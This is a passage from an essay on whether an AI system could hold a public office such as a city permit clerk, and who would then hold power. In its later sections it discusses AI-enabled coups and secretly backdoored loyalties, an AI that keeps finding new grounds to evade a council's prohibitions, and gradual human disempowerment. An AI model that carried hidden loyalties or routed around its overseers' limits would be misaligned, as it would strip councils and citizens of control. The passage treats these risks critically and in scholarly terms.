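Suppose the city council rewrites its rules so that, when Dana leaves, the post of permit clerk goes to a program. The program would then be the permit clerk, unlike a program that decides cases in Dana's name under a deeming rule, or Diella, which has only a title. If the council had the authority to pass such a rule, the courts might well uphold the program's permits, but many builders would still feel that something had gone wrong.

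Several philosophers and legal scholars have tried to explain what that might be. Most of them ask whether a program's power could be legitimate, by which they mean rightful, whereas Weber meant believed to be rightful. A program could hold an office lawfully but not legitimately. It could also control what people build in the city without having a lawful post or a rightful claim to one.

### Decisions in the public's name

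The Israeli legal scholar Alon Harel has argued, in work with Avihay Dorfman and with Gadi Perl, that an algorithm cannot make a decision in the name of the public. *Reclaiming the Public*, by Dorfman and Harel, distinguishes between acting *for* people and acting *in their name*. Parents may act very well for their children, but the bedtime rules they set are not the children's own. On this theory, citizens are free only if they can regard the laws and policies they live under as their own. Officials must therefore decide in a way that fits the citizens' outlook, and citizens must take some responsibility for the results.

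The usual defences of public officials are comparative. If officials deserve their powers because they are efficient, or loyal to the general interest, then a private firm or an AI system that did better should replace them. To avoid this conclusion, Dorfman and Harel base their argument on whose decision it is, which does not depend on who performs best.

Volokh (2026), in *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?*, a sceptical review of the book, sets out an account of how a permit clerk can decide in the voters' name without consulting them about every plot. She has to belong to a "community of practice", a group of officials who work out together what the public interest requires, and elected politicians have to be able to step in and change how the group works. A clerk who does the job well but relies only on her own judgment acts for herself. Dorfman and Harel had argued earlier,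 in *The Case Against Privatization*, that a private prison guard can do exactly what the state orders without *executing* its order. On their view, the punishment then fails to express the state's condemnation of the crime, and expressing that condemnation is what justifies punishment.

In *Why Not Artificial Intelligence?*, Dorfman and Harel (2024) hold that a decision is public only if it is transparent and people can take part in the process and challenge the result. They argue that AI systems often fail these conditions for structural reasons, so the failure will not disappear as the technology matures.

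Volokh doubts that anyone can act in the name of a whole population. A friend who studies your tastes before buying you a present still makes the choice himself, and a city contains thousands of people whose tastes conflict. Dorfman and Harel reply that officials need only be representative enough, taken as a whole. Volokh then points to institutions that don't fit their theory. Jurors apply their own views, have no continuing practice with other juries, and must not take instructions from politicians. Independent agencies are designed to keep politicians at a distance. Dorfman and Harel accept such agencies as public because the political community chose to insulate them and may change its mind. Volokh objects that the same is true of a private contractor.

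This objection matters for the program too. Dorfman and Harel define a public official by how she works, not by who employs her. They concede that a private firm's staff could in principle qualify, although they call the case "fantastic". So they cannot exclude the program just because of what it is, and have to show which condition it fails. The program might meet the condition about politicians better than Dana does, since a council could change its instructions in an afternoon but might need years to change a department's habits.

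The program is more likely to fail as a member of a community of practice. Frost (2024), in *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that administrators keep track of the public's many interests by talking to and criticising one another, and that they rely partly on unwritten practical knowledge. Frost calls the public quality of their decisions "deeply human" and argues that machine learning works too differently to fit into this practice, so the problem would remain even if engineers removed every bias and made the models easy to understand.

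This argument is convincing for a model that produces a risk score, because an inspector cannot ask it whether the score accounts for the old well under the plot. It is less convincing for current AI systems that can discuss the file with him, object to his reading of the code and revise their own. He might reasonably wonder whether such a system is taking part in the department's practice or only imitating it. But the difference would have to lie in something other than the conversation, and an argument based on how officials interact leaves that unspecified.

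In *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, Sarid and Ben-Zvi argue more narrowly that officials respect people as agents partly by giving them adequate reasons, and that nobody can give adequate reasons for a prediction no human understands. They also worry that, as agencies use more of these systems, less of public life will be explainable to anyone. Their argument applies only to opaque systems, whether or not humans run them. If a transparent program refuses permission for a house because the plot is 20 square metres too small, the builder can check the reason by measuring the plot.

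All of these arguments are about whoever makes the decision, who may not be the officeholder. If these arguments are sound, the permits that went out overnight in Dana's name were as defective as permits a program issues in its own name, even though Dana is human. Requiring a human officeholder would satisfy Dorfman and Harel only if she also made the decisions.

### Officials with something to lose

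Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, start instead with how organisations control their staff. Weber's ideal official carries out an order she disagrees with as if she agreed with it. In return she gets a secure job, a predictable career and little personal blame for decisions that follow the rules. Her superiors can hold her to this bargain because she could lose her rank, income or liberty, and people cannot simply decide to stop caring about these things.

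An engineer can build a program that responds to rewards and penalties, but an operator can switch that response off or delete the memory it depends on. Schmitz and Bryson conclude that no digital system can offer the "guaranteed responsiveness to penalty" that the law needs. They set aside the question of whether machines can be conscious, because their argument depends on whether a penalty reliably works. Removing a faulty program may be sensible, but they compare calling the removal punishment to claiming that swatting a fly holds it responsible.

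Schmitz and Bryson worry mainly about what they call an "ethics sink", where responsibility disappears because people assign it to something that cannot bear it. If the city blamed its program for approving houses on a flood plain, the supplier, the department head and the council could all escape blame. Schmitz and Bryson therefore class AI with a bureaucracy's procedures and records, as part of its "muscles, sinews, and ligaments". They welcome it provided that humans remain accountable for every decision and can check that the system works properly, and that it does not weaken the bureaucracy's other functions.

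One of those functions is to keep government stable. Officials differ in their moral outlook, so some of them will question an instruction that others would follow, and a few will report wrongdoing. A government that gave thousands of posts to one system could lose this resistance all at once. This objection seems to me different from the one about penalties, and in some ways better. But it applies to filling many offices with the same program, and has little bearing on whether a program could serve as a single permit clerk.

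Penalties do not always work on human officials either. Some officials can afford to lose their jobs, as Weber noticed, and the two secretaries in the Robodebt case had left before they could be penalized under the code. Legislators even remove penalties on purpose. American federal judges keep their posts and salaries for life so that fear of losing them will not affect their rulings. Schmitz and Bryson could answer that a judge who takes bribes still goes to prison, and that nobody can switch off her dislike of prison. That is fair, but it makes penalties a last resort against serious wrongdoing rather than what keeps every official doing the job.

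It is also unclear why a program should need to fear penalties. Superiors threaten a careless clerk because they cannot correct her carelessness directly, whereas engineers can retrain a program. But the same access could be used to corrupt the program, and someone has to decide which changes to make. The argument from penalties therefore gives the city a good reason to make that person answerable for the program, but a weaker reason to say that the program could not be the clerk.

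### Answering for the office

Ceva and Ferretti (2026) argue in *Office Accountability* that officials owe one another an account of what they do, because the roles in an institution depend on each other. How Dana uses her powers, for example, affects whether the flood engineer and the building inspector can do their own jobs properly. By asking for and giving such accounts, officials also work out what their institution's principles require in cases the regulations don't cover.

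Their subject is good government, not AI, but the duty they describe would be demanding for a program. It could explain its own decisions with a record of the rules it had applied, but it would also have to call its colleagues to account, for instance by asking the inspector why every house his cousin builds passes on the first visit. An AI system could be set up to ask such questions, but it is harder to say whether it could *owe* anyone an answer. If Dana hides a mistake from the inspector, she wrongs him and he can resent her for it, whereas if the program leaves the same mistake out of its report, he will probably complain to the supplier rather than resent the program.

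Carpenter adds that the public brings petitions to an office, and that a holder who falls short of its duties can lose it. The Massachusetts constitution of 1780 gave the people a right to make their officers "return to private life". A program can receive petitions at any hour, and a council can remove it more easily than it could dismiss Dana. Removing it would protect builders from further mistakes, but the program has no private life to return to and, as far as anyone can tell, would lose nothing it values.

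The political philosopher Hannah Arendt (1906–1975) feared that bureaucracies had already become unaccountable even with human beings in their offices. In *On Violence* (1970), she called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody" because no person in its intricate system of bureaus can be held responsible. Tyranny was traditionally defined as government that does not account for itself, and Arendt thought rule by Nobody was the worst tyranny by that definition because no one was left who could even be asked to answer for its actions.

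She had seen one way of reversing this at the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps and claimed to have been a mere functionary. In her book on the trial, she observed that a court turns the cogs of a machine back into human beings. A court can do this only if the officeholder was a human being.

Ordinary offices often fail the standards these writers set. A disappointed builder may get no answer even if every official is telling the truth. Dana may say that she only applies the code, her superior that he never interferes with the clerks, and the council that it cannot discuss individual cases.

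A program would not necessarily qualify as well as human officials do. The Robodebt commission could criticise Kathryn Campbell for her silence because she had a duty to speak. People still have a duty when they break it, but if nobody can sensibly accuse a program of breaking a duty, it may not have one. But the builder mostly wants to know why he cannot build and who can put it right. He might do better with a program and one named official who had to answer for it than with three people who each refer him to the others. That official could be the human being Arendt's courtroom requires, so the permit clerk need not be human.

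### If an office is only its powers and duties

The opposing case is that rules create an office and give it powers and duties, so anything that can exercise those powers and perform those duties could hold it. Tichý's function would work just as well if the holder were a program. On this view, a requirement that the holder be human is an eligibility rule, and legislatures change such rules. In 1780, for example, Massachusetts required its officers to own property and swear that they were Christians. The comparison is limited, though, because the people whom such rules excluded could already do the work and answer for it.

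The law has also accepted human officeholders who could not carry out their duties. Henry VI became king of England in 1422, when he was nine months old. He could not give a reason, fear a penalty or read a petition, and a council of lords governed in his name for years. Most arguments for requiring human officeholders are arguments for requiring abilities that adults normally have, and a baby has none of them. One could reply that a baby will grow up, and that hereditary monarchy is a poor model for choosing officials. Both points are reasonable, but they concern whether the arrangement was a good one, and Henry was king either way.

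Ludwig would set a stricter limit, since he requires the holder of a role to accept it and use her own judgement. An infant king does neither. A program can produce the words "I accept" and weigh considerations, but philosophers disagree about whether this amounts to acceptance or judgement in Ludwig's sense. An opponent of his requirement would say that builders need correct permits, whether or not the clerk has an inner life. The majority in *Pintarich* would have disagreed, since they required a mental process behind a decision.

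### Companies as trustees and directors

The company is the best existing example of a non-human officeholder. William Blackstone, whose eighteenth-century *Commentaries* became the standard guide to English law, thought that a corporation could not be the executor of a will because it could not take the oath. He also thought it could not be a trustee, who holds property for someone else's benefit, because no court could imprison it for refusing to carry out the trust. Schmitz and Bryson make a similar argument about AI some 250 years later.

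Lawyers found ways around both difficulties. English courts now authorize a trust company, in its own name, to administer a dead person's estate, and one of its officers swears any statement the court requires. Banks and trust companies serve as trustees all over the world. If one misuses the money, the beneficiaries can sue it, and it must make good the loss from its own assets. A company also has an advantage over a human trustee because it need not die, and a trust may last for a century.

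Lawmakers have been less willing to let companies direct other companies. Delaware, where many large American businesses are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being. Australia has the same rule, as does Germany for the boards of public companies. Britain has required at least one human director since 2008. Parliament passed a general ban on corporate directors in 2015, partly to make it easier to see who controls a company, but ten years later ministers had not brought it into force.

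The British case *Revenue and Customs Commissioners v Holland* (2010) shows how letting a company hold an office can protect the person who makes its decisions. Holland was a director of a company that was lawfully the only director of 42 others. Those companies paid dividends without keeping back enough money for their taxes, and became insolvent. The tax authority wanted Holland to repay the dividends himself. The Supreme Court refused by three votes to two, because he had acted throughout as a director of the corporate director and not of the 42 companies.

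French law allows a non-human officeholder while ensuring that a human can be held liable. A company may sit on another company's board, but it must name a permanent human representative, who has the same civil and criminal liability as if she were the director.

Corporate trustees are poor evidence that an office can do without human judgement, because a trust company decides nothing until its staff do. The staff consider the beneficiaries' requests and can lose their jobs for handling them badly. The company responds to a fine because its managers and shareholders would rather keep the money. These people supply everything that the critics of AI officeholders want from an official, although they do not hold the office themselves.

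Corporate trustees are much better evidence that the *holder* of an office need not be human. The staff of a trust company may all change during the life of a trust, and the trustee remains the same. If the company let software decide which beneficiaries should have money for school fees, a court might find that the company had neglected its duty to consider their requests, but the company would still be the trustee. The law has already separated holding an office from deciding its cases. A corporate trustee holds the office while human beings make its decisions, and a deeming rule treats a human officeholder as having made a decision that something else made.

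The American law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that existing law would let a program control a company. Someone would set up a limited liability company, bind it by its operating agreement to follow the program's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving the company with no members. Other scholars doubt that courts would allow this. If they did, the program could act through a legal person that owned property and could be sued, which the Albanian court did not find in Diella. No one inside the company, however, would care if it lost its assets.

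A program also has people behind it, such as the engineers who built it and the city staff who run it, but their relation to it differs from that of officers to their company. When a trust company's manager signs a payment, the law treats the signature as the company's act. Nobody treats an engineer's work on a program as the program's own act, because the program is the engineer's product. A legislature could still borrow the French solution and make a named person liable for whatever a program did in office. The program would then legally be the permit clerk, but the critics would probably say that the named person was the only real official.

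The corporate examples mostly come from private law, and countries disagree about letting companies use the state's force. Israel's Supreme Court struck down a law allowing private prisons in 2009. According to Volokh, the court based its decision on the firms' economic motives and would have found a human rights violation even if prisoners were treated the same as in a public prison. American courts permit private prisons and give their inmates the same constitutional rights as other prisoners. So a company's record as a trustee does not show that it could legitimately run a prison, and it shows even less about whether a program could legitimately issue permits.

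### Power without the post

Even if only human beings may hold an office, a program can still control the office's decisions. If Dana stays in her post and approves whatever the program recommends, its recommendations determine what people build, although the program, like Voigt in Köpenick, has neither a post nor a rightful claim to one. Conversely, a council could lawfully make the program its permit clerk, and the police could ignore the program's orders to stop work.

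Company law already has to deal with directors who hold the post but leave the decisions to someone else. A board could easily satisfy Delaware's requirement of human directors while adopting an AI system's plan at every meeting. English law addresses this problem by requiring directors to exercise independent judgement. They may take and follow advice, but they have to make up their own minds. The duty is hard to enforce because careful agreement looks the same as rubber-stamping, as it does with the arbitrators who sign an AI system's drafts. Dana's signature would raise the same difficulty, so a city that wanted a human permit clerk would have to give her enough time to read the plans and make it safe for her to refuse what the program had approved.

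## If an AI system fills the role, who holds the power?

Suppose that Dana leaves and the council lawfully makes an AI system the permit clerk. The system orders a builder to stop work, and he stops. Anyone who knows how offices have passed from one person to the next might conclude that the system now has power, and could argue for this in four steps:

1. An office carries power that its holder lacks outside it.
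2. That power passes to whoever fills the office next.
3. An AI system could fill an office.
4. An AI system could therefore hold power.

The evidence for the first two steps is precedent: the many successions in which one person has taken over another's post.

Someone who thinks an office's power belongs only to its holder can accept those two steps, at least on the modest version of the view. Dana had the power because she held the post, so a program in the same post would have it too. To reject the argument, he would have to deny that the conclusion follows from the third step. He could say that power requires a will, and that a program can hold a post without having one. The power would then belong to nobody, or to the people who use the program.

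Someone who thinks the power consists in many people's attitudes and actions would object to the second step. A new clerk gets the old clerk's power only if builders, police officers and judges treat her as they treated her predecessor. They have done so for human clerks, but in several experiments people obeyed a robot or an AI supervisor less readily than a human one. If the police hesitated to enforce a program's orders, much of the clerk's practical power could disappear when the program took over.

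The argument works for legal power despite both objections. If a valid rule makes the program the permit clerk, its permits change people's rights, and nobody has to show that it wants anything. This conclusion is modest, because the council can take the power back by repealing the rule. People who worry about AI systems holding power usually mean the ability to get one's way. Precedent is a poor guide to that kind of power, because earlier officeholders either made their own decisions or had people deciding for them.

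### Four candidates in one permit office

In a permit office run by an AI system, the practical power might belong to the office, the system, the council that appoints and instructs it, or the company that supplies it. Weber's definition of power suggests testing whether outcomes would change if a candidate wanted something different, and whether other people would find that candidate hard to stop. An AI system may not want anything in the ordinary sense, so the first test in its case is whether outcomes would change if its training had given it different tendencies.

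The office fails the first test because it has no wishes. The council can change which houses people build by rewriting the clerk's duties, but this reflects a change in the council's wishes. The answers for the other three candidates depend on how much discretion the rules leave the system and on who can check it.

| Candidate | Fixed rules | Wide discretion with review | Wide discretion that nobody can check |
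|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | Its tendencies matter only as errors, which builders can prove | Its tendencies change outcomes until reviewers notice | Its tendencies change outcomes indefinitely |
| Council | Changes outcomes through the code; voters and courts can stop it | Changes outcomes by instructing and correcting the system | Changes outcomes only if the system still follows instructions |
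| Supplier | Can alter or withdraw the program; the city can replace it | Can change outcomes with an update until reviewers notice | Can change outcomes without anyone noticing |

Suppose an AI system decides the city's building applications, and the code fixes plot sizes and heights so exactly that every application has one right answer. If the council raises the minimum plot size, some houses that would have passed now fail. If training had biased the system against flat roofs, a builder could prove from the code that his roof was legal. The supplier could secretly alter the program to favour a friend, but the city could catch this by running the same applications through a rival's program. So the council holds the power, within the limits that voters and courts set, and exercises it through the system.

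The supplier's strongest leverage is the threat to withdraw. Schmitz and Bryson warn that an AI system on which a government depends can be used for blackmail. With a fixed code, though, the city could buy another program or go back to hiring clerks.

Now suppose that 300 of the 1,000 applications require a judgement, such as whether a house suits its street. Ten human clerks would handle about 30 of these each. If one clerk came to dislike modern designs and refused nine houses that she would once have approved, the other nine clerks would decide as before. If a single model handled all 300 applications and an update gave it the same bias, it would refuse 90 houses that it would once have approved.

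The larger error is also easier to find. Suppose a board of architects re-examines a random tenth of the judgement cases, 30 in all. The chance that this sample includes none of the clerk's nine bad refusals is about 38%, while the chance that it includes none of the model's 90 is less than one in 40,000. Copies of one model can therefore do more harm than a varied staff, but reviewers should notice the harm sooner, unless they share the prejudice or consult another copy of the model.

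If the review board works, the system's position is much like a disability examiner's. Its tendencies decide some cases, but other people can overrule it, and the council can order a correction. Outcomes can also change without anyone intending it. If the supplier makes its model more cautious for all its customers, the city may get fewer houses, even though nobody at the company had a view on housing. The update would have caused the refusals, but it would be odd to say the supplier had imposed its will on the builders.

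In the version with no effective check, the system forecasts how each house will affect flooding and traffic over fifty years. Its forecasts rest on more data than any engineer could study, so the architects can no longer tell a good refusal from a bad one. Everyone who knew how to run a permit office by hand has retired.

Even if the council cannot check any individual decision, the power may not belong to the system. If the council tells it to favour cheap housing and more cheap housing follows, the council still controls the general direction. If the supplier can quietly retrain the model to favour its own property company, the supplier has more power than the council. Control is left entirely to the system's own tendencies only if neither the council nor the supplier can change what it does.

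The AI system still might not have power in Weber's sense, which is the ability to carry out one's own will despite resistance. A river that shifts its course can move a clerk's jurisdiction, and perhaps nobody can stop it, but the river has no will. An AI system would look different if it kept finding ways around obstacles. Suppose it decides planning applications, and the council forbids it to refuse houses because of traffic. It starts refusing the same houses because of drainage, and when the council forbids that too, it refuses them because of noise. If this went on, the simplest explanation would be that the system was pursuing a goal against resistance. Philosophers could still argue about whether it had a will, but the answer would make little difference to a builder whose applications kept being refused.

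### A machine that works for whoever controls it

Weber compared bureaucracies to machines long before a machine could replace a clerk. In *Max Weber on Bureaucratization in 1909*, he told an audience that no machinery in the world worked as precisely or as cheaply as "this human machine". In his chapter on bureaucracy, reprinted in *The Anthropology of the State*, he wrote that a developed bureaucracy compares with other organisations as a machine does with production by hand. The individual official is a small cog who normally cannot start or stop the mechanism, because only the people at the very top can.

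Because officials owe loyalty to impersonal purposes rather than to a lord, Weber thought the apparatus was "easily made to work for anybody" who knew how to gain control of it. He believed this was making revolutions rarer, since people who wanted to take over a state could stage a coup and give orders to the existing institutions instead of building new ones. On this account, whoever controls the apparatus holds the power, and the same would be true of a permit office staffed by AI.

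In the same chapter, Weber gives a less reassuring account, in which trained officials usually prevail over their political masters. He also warns that a bureaucracy's value as an instrument does not show how much influence its own opinions have. The two accounts are compatible, because a machine can work for anyone who knows how to control it even if hardly anyone knows how.

Weber's *Parliament and Government in Germany* (1918) describes how a ruler can be mistaken about who is in control. A monarch who can dismiss his leading minister at will believes that he governs personally, but his officials exercise power behind him without having to answer for it. Without a strong parliament, he can check on them only through reports from other officials, and everything "goes round in circles". A council that used one AI system to check another would have the same problem if both systems made the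 same mistakes.

*The Chancellor Trap* (2026) applies this idea to AI. It argues that systems that control what officials report, which facts reach whom and how a draft begins could move the real judgement to the secretariat and leave the ruler with the ceremonies. It sees this as the danger, rather than a dramatic seizure of power by conscious machines. Its example is Robodebt, which it says continued long after complaints would have overwhelmed a bureaucracy without computers. That is plausible given the number of debt notices, but the scheme also lasted because senior officials kept quiet about its legal problem.

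In the 1918 work, Weber also described a lifeless machine as "congealed spirit", meaning human thought in solid form, and wrote that this is what enables it to force people into its service. He called a bureaucracy a "living machine" in which the same congealed thought takes the form of training, rules and ranks. Together with factory machines, he wrote, it was building the housing of a future serfdom, to which people might one day have to submit as powerlessly as the slaves of ancient Egypt.

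Weber predicted this serfdom only if people decided that good administration by officials was all that mattered in how their affairs were run. He also thought one check still worked, because state officials and the managers of private firms ran separate bureaucracies that could oppose each other. He feared that nationalising industry would merge them. AI could weaken this check without nationalisation, for example if a builder used a company's model to write an application and the state used the same company's model to decide it.

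"Congealed spirit" describes a program with fixed rules well, because the council and the programmers did the thinking beforehand. It describes a system with wide discretion less well. People chose the system's training data and goals, but nobody thought through the judgement it would reach about a particular house. Tracing such a system back to its makers is therefore not enough to establish whose will prevailed.

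### The same town halls under the Nazis

Weber gave only anecdotes for his claim that the apparatus works for anyone who takes control of it. Heldring (2025), in *The Cost of State-Building*, tested a similar claim with evidence from Germany. Prussia, which unified the country in 1871, had built unusually capable local government during the nineteenth century. Heldring compared formerly Prussian towns with towns that had belonged to other German states, all within 50 kilometres of Prussia's old borders.

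The formerly Prussian towns were better at building roads and collecting rubbish, and the gap was the same before and after the Nazis took power in 1933. They were also better at helping the Nazis murder Jews, deporting 36% more for a Jewish population of a given size in 1939. The secret police ran the transports, but town officials kept track of where Jewish residents lived, drew up lists and organised the journey to the station. In data Heldring collected on 425 trains, deportations were more effective at stops in former Prussia than at other stops of the same train, so differences between trains or their crews cannot explain the result.

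Prussian towns do not appear to have been more antisemitic. Heldring examined 744 attacks and other incidents of harassment from before 1933, mostly carried out by party thugs without help from the town hall, and found no difference between the two groups of towns. He calls the capacity of local government "fungible". Nobody had trained these officials to deport anyone, but the work resembled what they already did. Kellogg Insight's *Is an Efficient Government Always a Good Thing?* reports an estimate of roughly 6,000 additional deportations across Germany, taken from an earlier version of the study. Heldring told the magazine that splitting the work among many people made each small step seem innocuous.

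This is good evidence that new rulers can use the power of existing offices. When the regime's aims changed, the outcomes changed, and most officials did not stop it. But the officials also made some difference. The Prussian effect appeared mainly where the Nazi vote had been high, where senior district administrators had begun deportations before the central orders of 1941, and where local government was more hierarchical. It was also stronger in towns that had made more of their office staff *Beamte* (tenured officials), partly as a reward for commitment to the service.

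Those measures are indirect. A high Nazi vote could mean that voters were not going to punish officials for deporting people, or that the officials' neighbours were eager to help. Still, the findings are uncomfortable for anyone who expects a good bureaucracy to resist a bad government. Even Weber's ideal official could object to an order he thought wrong but had to carry it out if his superior insisted. Many economists have hoped that impartial officials would at least be slow to carry out illegal orders. In Germany, the Nazis made their orders legal by changing the law first, so Heldring cannot tell what the officials would have done with illegal ones.

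A new government could similarly put an AI permit office to new uses. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) argues that the reforms that make AI acceptable in public administration can help later insiders abuse it. To keep AI-assisted decisions accountable, an agency specifies and records what will pass review. This makes the boundary between approval and refusal more stable, so people who arrive with the next government can learn exactly where it lies. In the permit office, a new mayor's staff could try different wordings until the system approved a friend's tower block and the architects found nothing to object to. They could probe human reviewers in the same way, but the differing tastes of ten architects are harder to learn than one fixed procedure.

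### Officials who can refuse

In April 1933 the Nazis passed a law to dismiss Jewish civil servants and political opponents, but they still needed the cooperation of the people who remained in office. Human officials can refuse an order, leak it or resign. With an AI system, a government might only have to change the system's instructions to change its conduct, and the change would reach every copy at once.

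*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this difference could eventually cause people to lose their influence over the state. In its account, states serve their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a totalitarian regime needs people to staff its security forces. That dependence can weaken in states that live on oil revenue, where rulers who do not need taxes have less reason to listen to taxpayers.

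AI could weaken all these ties at once. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI officials, if successfully controlled, do not take bribes, build up their own following or defy orders on principle. Governments would find this attractive, and honest ones would have good reasons to. Citizens might get faster permits and less crime but lose influence over the people in charge. Elections could continue, with politicians relying on AI systems for advice on what to enact and even on what the law already is. Officials might then need more AI to review the first systems' work.

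People could lose influence over institutions staffed by AI systems even if no system sought power and each one followed its instructions faithfully. Kulveit and colleagues therefore say that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough. The argument applies more to replacing thousands of officials than to replacing one. A city whose permit clerk is a program still has human police officers and judges, who can refuse to enforce its orders. If programs did those jobs too, the council's instructions could be carried out without passing through anyone who might object.

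Heldring's findings suggest that human officials are too weak a safeguard to support this argument, since well-run town halls did what the regime asked. But Kulveit and colleagues claim only that human staff keep states somewhat tied to human needs, and a safeguard that works only sometimes can still be worth having.

Another objection is that the process may not keep going. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises the mechanisms behind such scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress while human beings gradually lose power. A few disasters on the scale of Robodebt might interrupt the process by turning voters against automated government. But Australia authorised computer decisions about disability support after Robodebt, so a scandal does not guarantee that a government will stop.

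Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) describe a faster route in *AI-enabled coups*. Anyone seizing a state has always needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate. If AI systems could do the work of these people, a small group might not need them. The report identifies three main dangers. A leader could give government posts to AI systems that are loyal only to him. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a system that appears to serve everybody. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI capable enough to plan and carry out the coup.

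Suppose an engineer at the supplier gives the permit system a secret loyalty by training it to obey a hidden instruction from him. The office, the program and the council's orders would all look the same as before, and every permit might be correct for years. But the engineer would have power over building in the city without holding any office there, because he could control the system's decisions whenever he chose and nobody else would know to stop him.

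Shared dispositions could also protect people. A developer could train its models to refuse to help with a coup, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend, and every copy might then refuse together, with a unity few human armies have had. The protection would last only as long as nobody could retrain the models, so whoever controlled the training would still have much of the power.

A reader who replied to *AI-enabled coups* doubted that the leader of such a coup would end up in charge. The leader would have to trust the AI systems to seize power for him, and could not easily use people to control those systems while they did so. If the systems had aims of their own, they could keep the power. The reader added that if they immediately handed it back, that would be a sign that the methods for making AI follow its users' wishes were working.

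*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) questions whether rulers could rely on such systems at all. It argues that authoritarian states depend on virtues such as loyalty and sacrifice, which AI agents can only simulate. This may be true, but a dictator might not care. Domination in Weber's sense requires only obedience, and a program that always obeys is more useful to a dictator than a loyal general who sometimes hesitates. The lack of real loyalty would matter most in unforeseen situations, where there was no command to obey and the dictator had to hope that the system would act in his interest.

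### Rulers whose reasoning nobody can follow

Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, argues that theories of government have always assumed "cognitive comparability", meaning that rulers and ruled think in broadly the same way. John Rawls wanted citizens to be able to assess the reasons for using political power. Joseph Raz thought an authority could be legitimate if following it helped people do what they already had reason to do and they could judge its record. Philip Pettit held that people are free only if they can effectively contest the decisions of those who could interfere in their lives. People cannot do any of these things if they cannot understand what the ruler is doing.

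Rost tests the theories on an imaginary case that he makes as favourable as he can. A system far more intelligent than any human institution has a limited role, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. It tries to do its job, and human institutions can suspend or replace it and must renew its mandate regularly. Rost then asks whether the arrangement meets six conditions: legitimacy, accountability, openness to correction, freedom from domination, limited scope, and the ability to survive failures. ("Domination" here has Pettit's meaning, an uncontrolled capacity to interfere in people's lives, whether or not anyone uses it.)

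Rost finds failures on four of the six that better technology alone would not fix. Better-designed institutions might fix two of them. Using several systems with different goals might avoid the single point of failure created by relying on one, and courts could police the limits of the system's role. But that role would tend to grow, because legislatures would keep giving more work to a system that did it well, especially in a crisis. The failures of legitimacy and non-domination are harder to fix, and Rost thinks they call for new political theory.

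His most useful observation is that checks which normally work separately would fail together. A central bank's reasoning may be obscure, but legislators can still question its governor, check inflation against the target and appoint someone else. A builder who gets no clear reasons from Dana can appeal to the board of architects, and the council can overrule them both. Once nobody can tell a good refusal from a bad one, the reasons, the appeal and the council's oversight all lose their value.

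Rost considers the objection that this result is circular, since he takes his conditions from democratic theory, which requires people to understand their rulers, and applies them to a ruler he has defined as beyond human understanding. He replies that he has not rigged the conditions, because they give mixed results for existing institutions. This is only partly convincing. Mixed results for central banks and courts show that the conditions are fair to institutions people can understand, but a ruler nobody understands will always fail a test that requires understanding. His better reply is that the failure exposes an assumption that political theorists had never needed to state and can now reconsider.

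Theorists did not always make this assumption, though. Plato wanted philosophers to rule because they knew things that most citizens could not grasp. Weber thought that even powerful politicians were amateurs beside their officials. Rost would answer that these gaps had limits, since a diligent enough reader can eventually follow a 200-page judgment by a human judge. Most builders will never learn hydrology, but a builder can hire a hydrologist to read the clerk's flood report and find the mistake. People need someone on their side who can check the decision, even if they cannot check it themselves.

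A large gap in intelligence does not always remove that possibility, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Engineers could test an AI system's drainage plan on a model of the river even if none of them would have thought of it, though they could not test a forecast of what a street will be like in fifty years. A council could therefore keep control over a very capable system by giving it mainly work whose results people can check. Rost similarly suggests that such a system's role may have to stay within areas where people can judge it by its results.

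Rost points out that a formal right to switch the system off would help less than it seems to if nobody is in a position to use it. The council can dismiss a system without understanding it, just as a patient can leave a surgeon without understanding surgery. But it needs some way to know when to do so, and someone else who can issue permits the next morning. If it has neither, the system is indispensable, but that does not make it powerful, as Weber said of slaves. The supplier is better placed to benefit, because it can demand a higher price or a change in the building code in return for keeping the system running.
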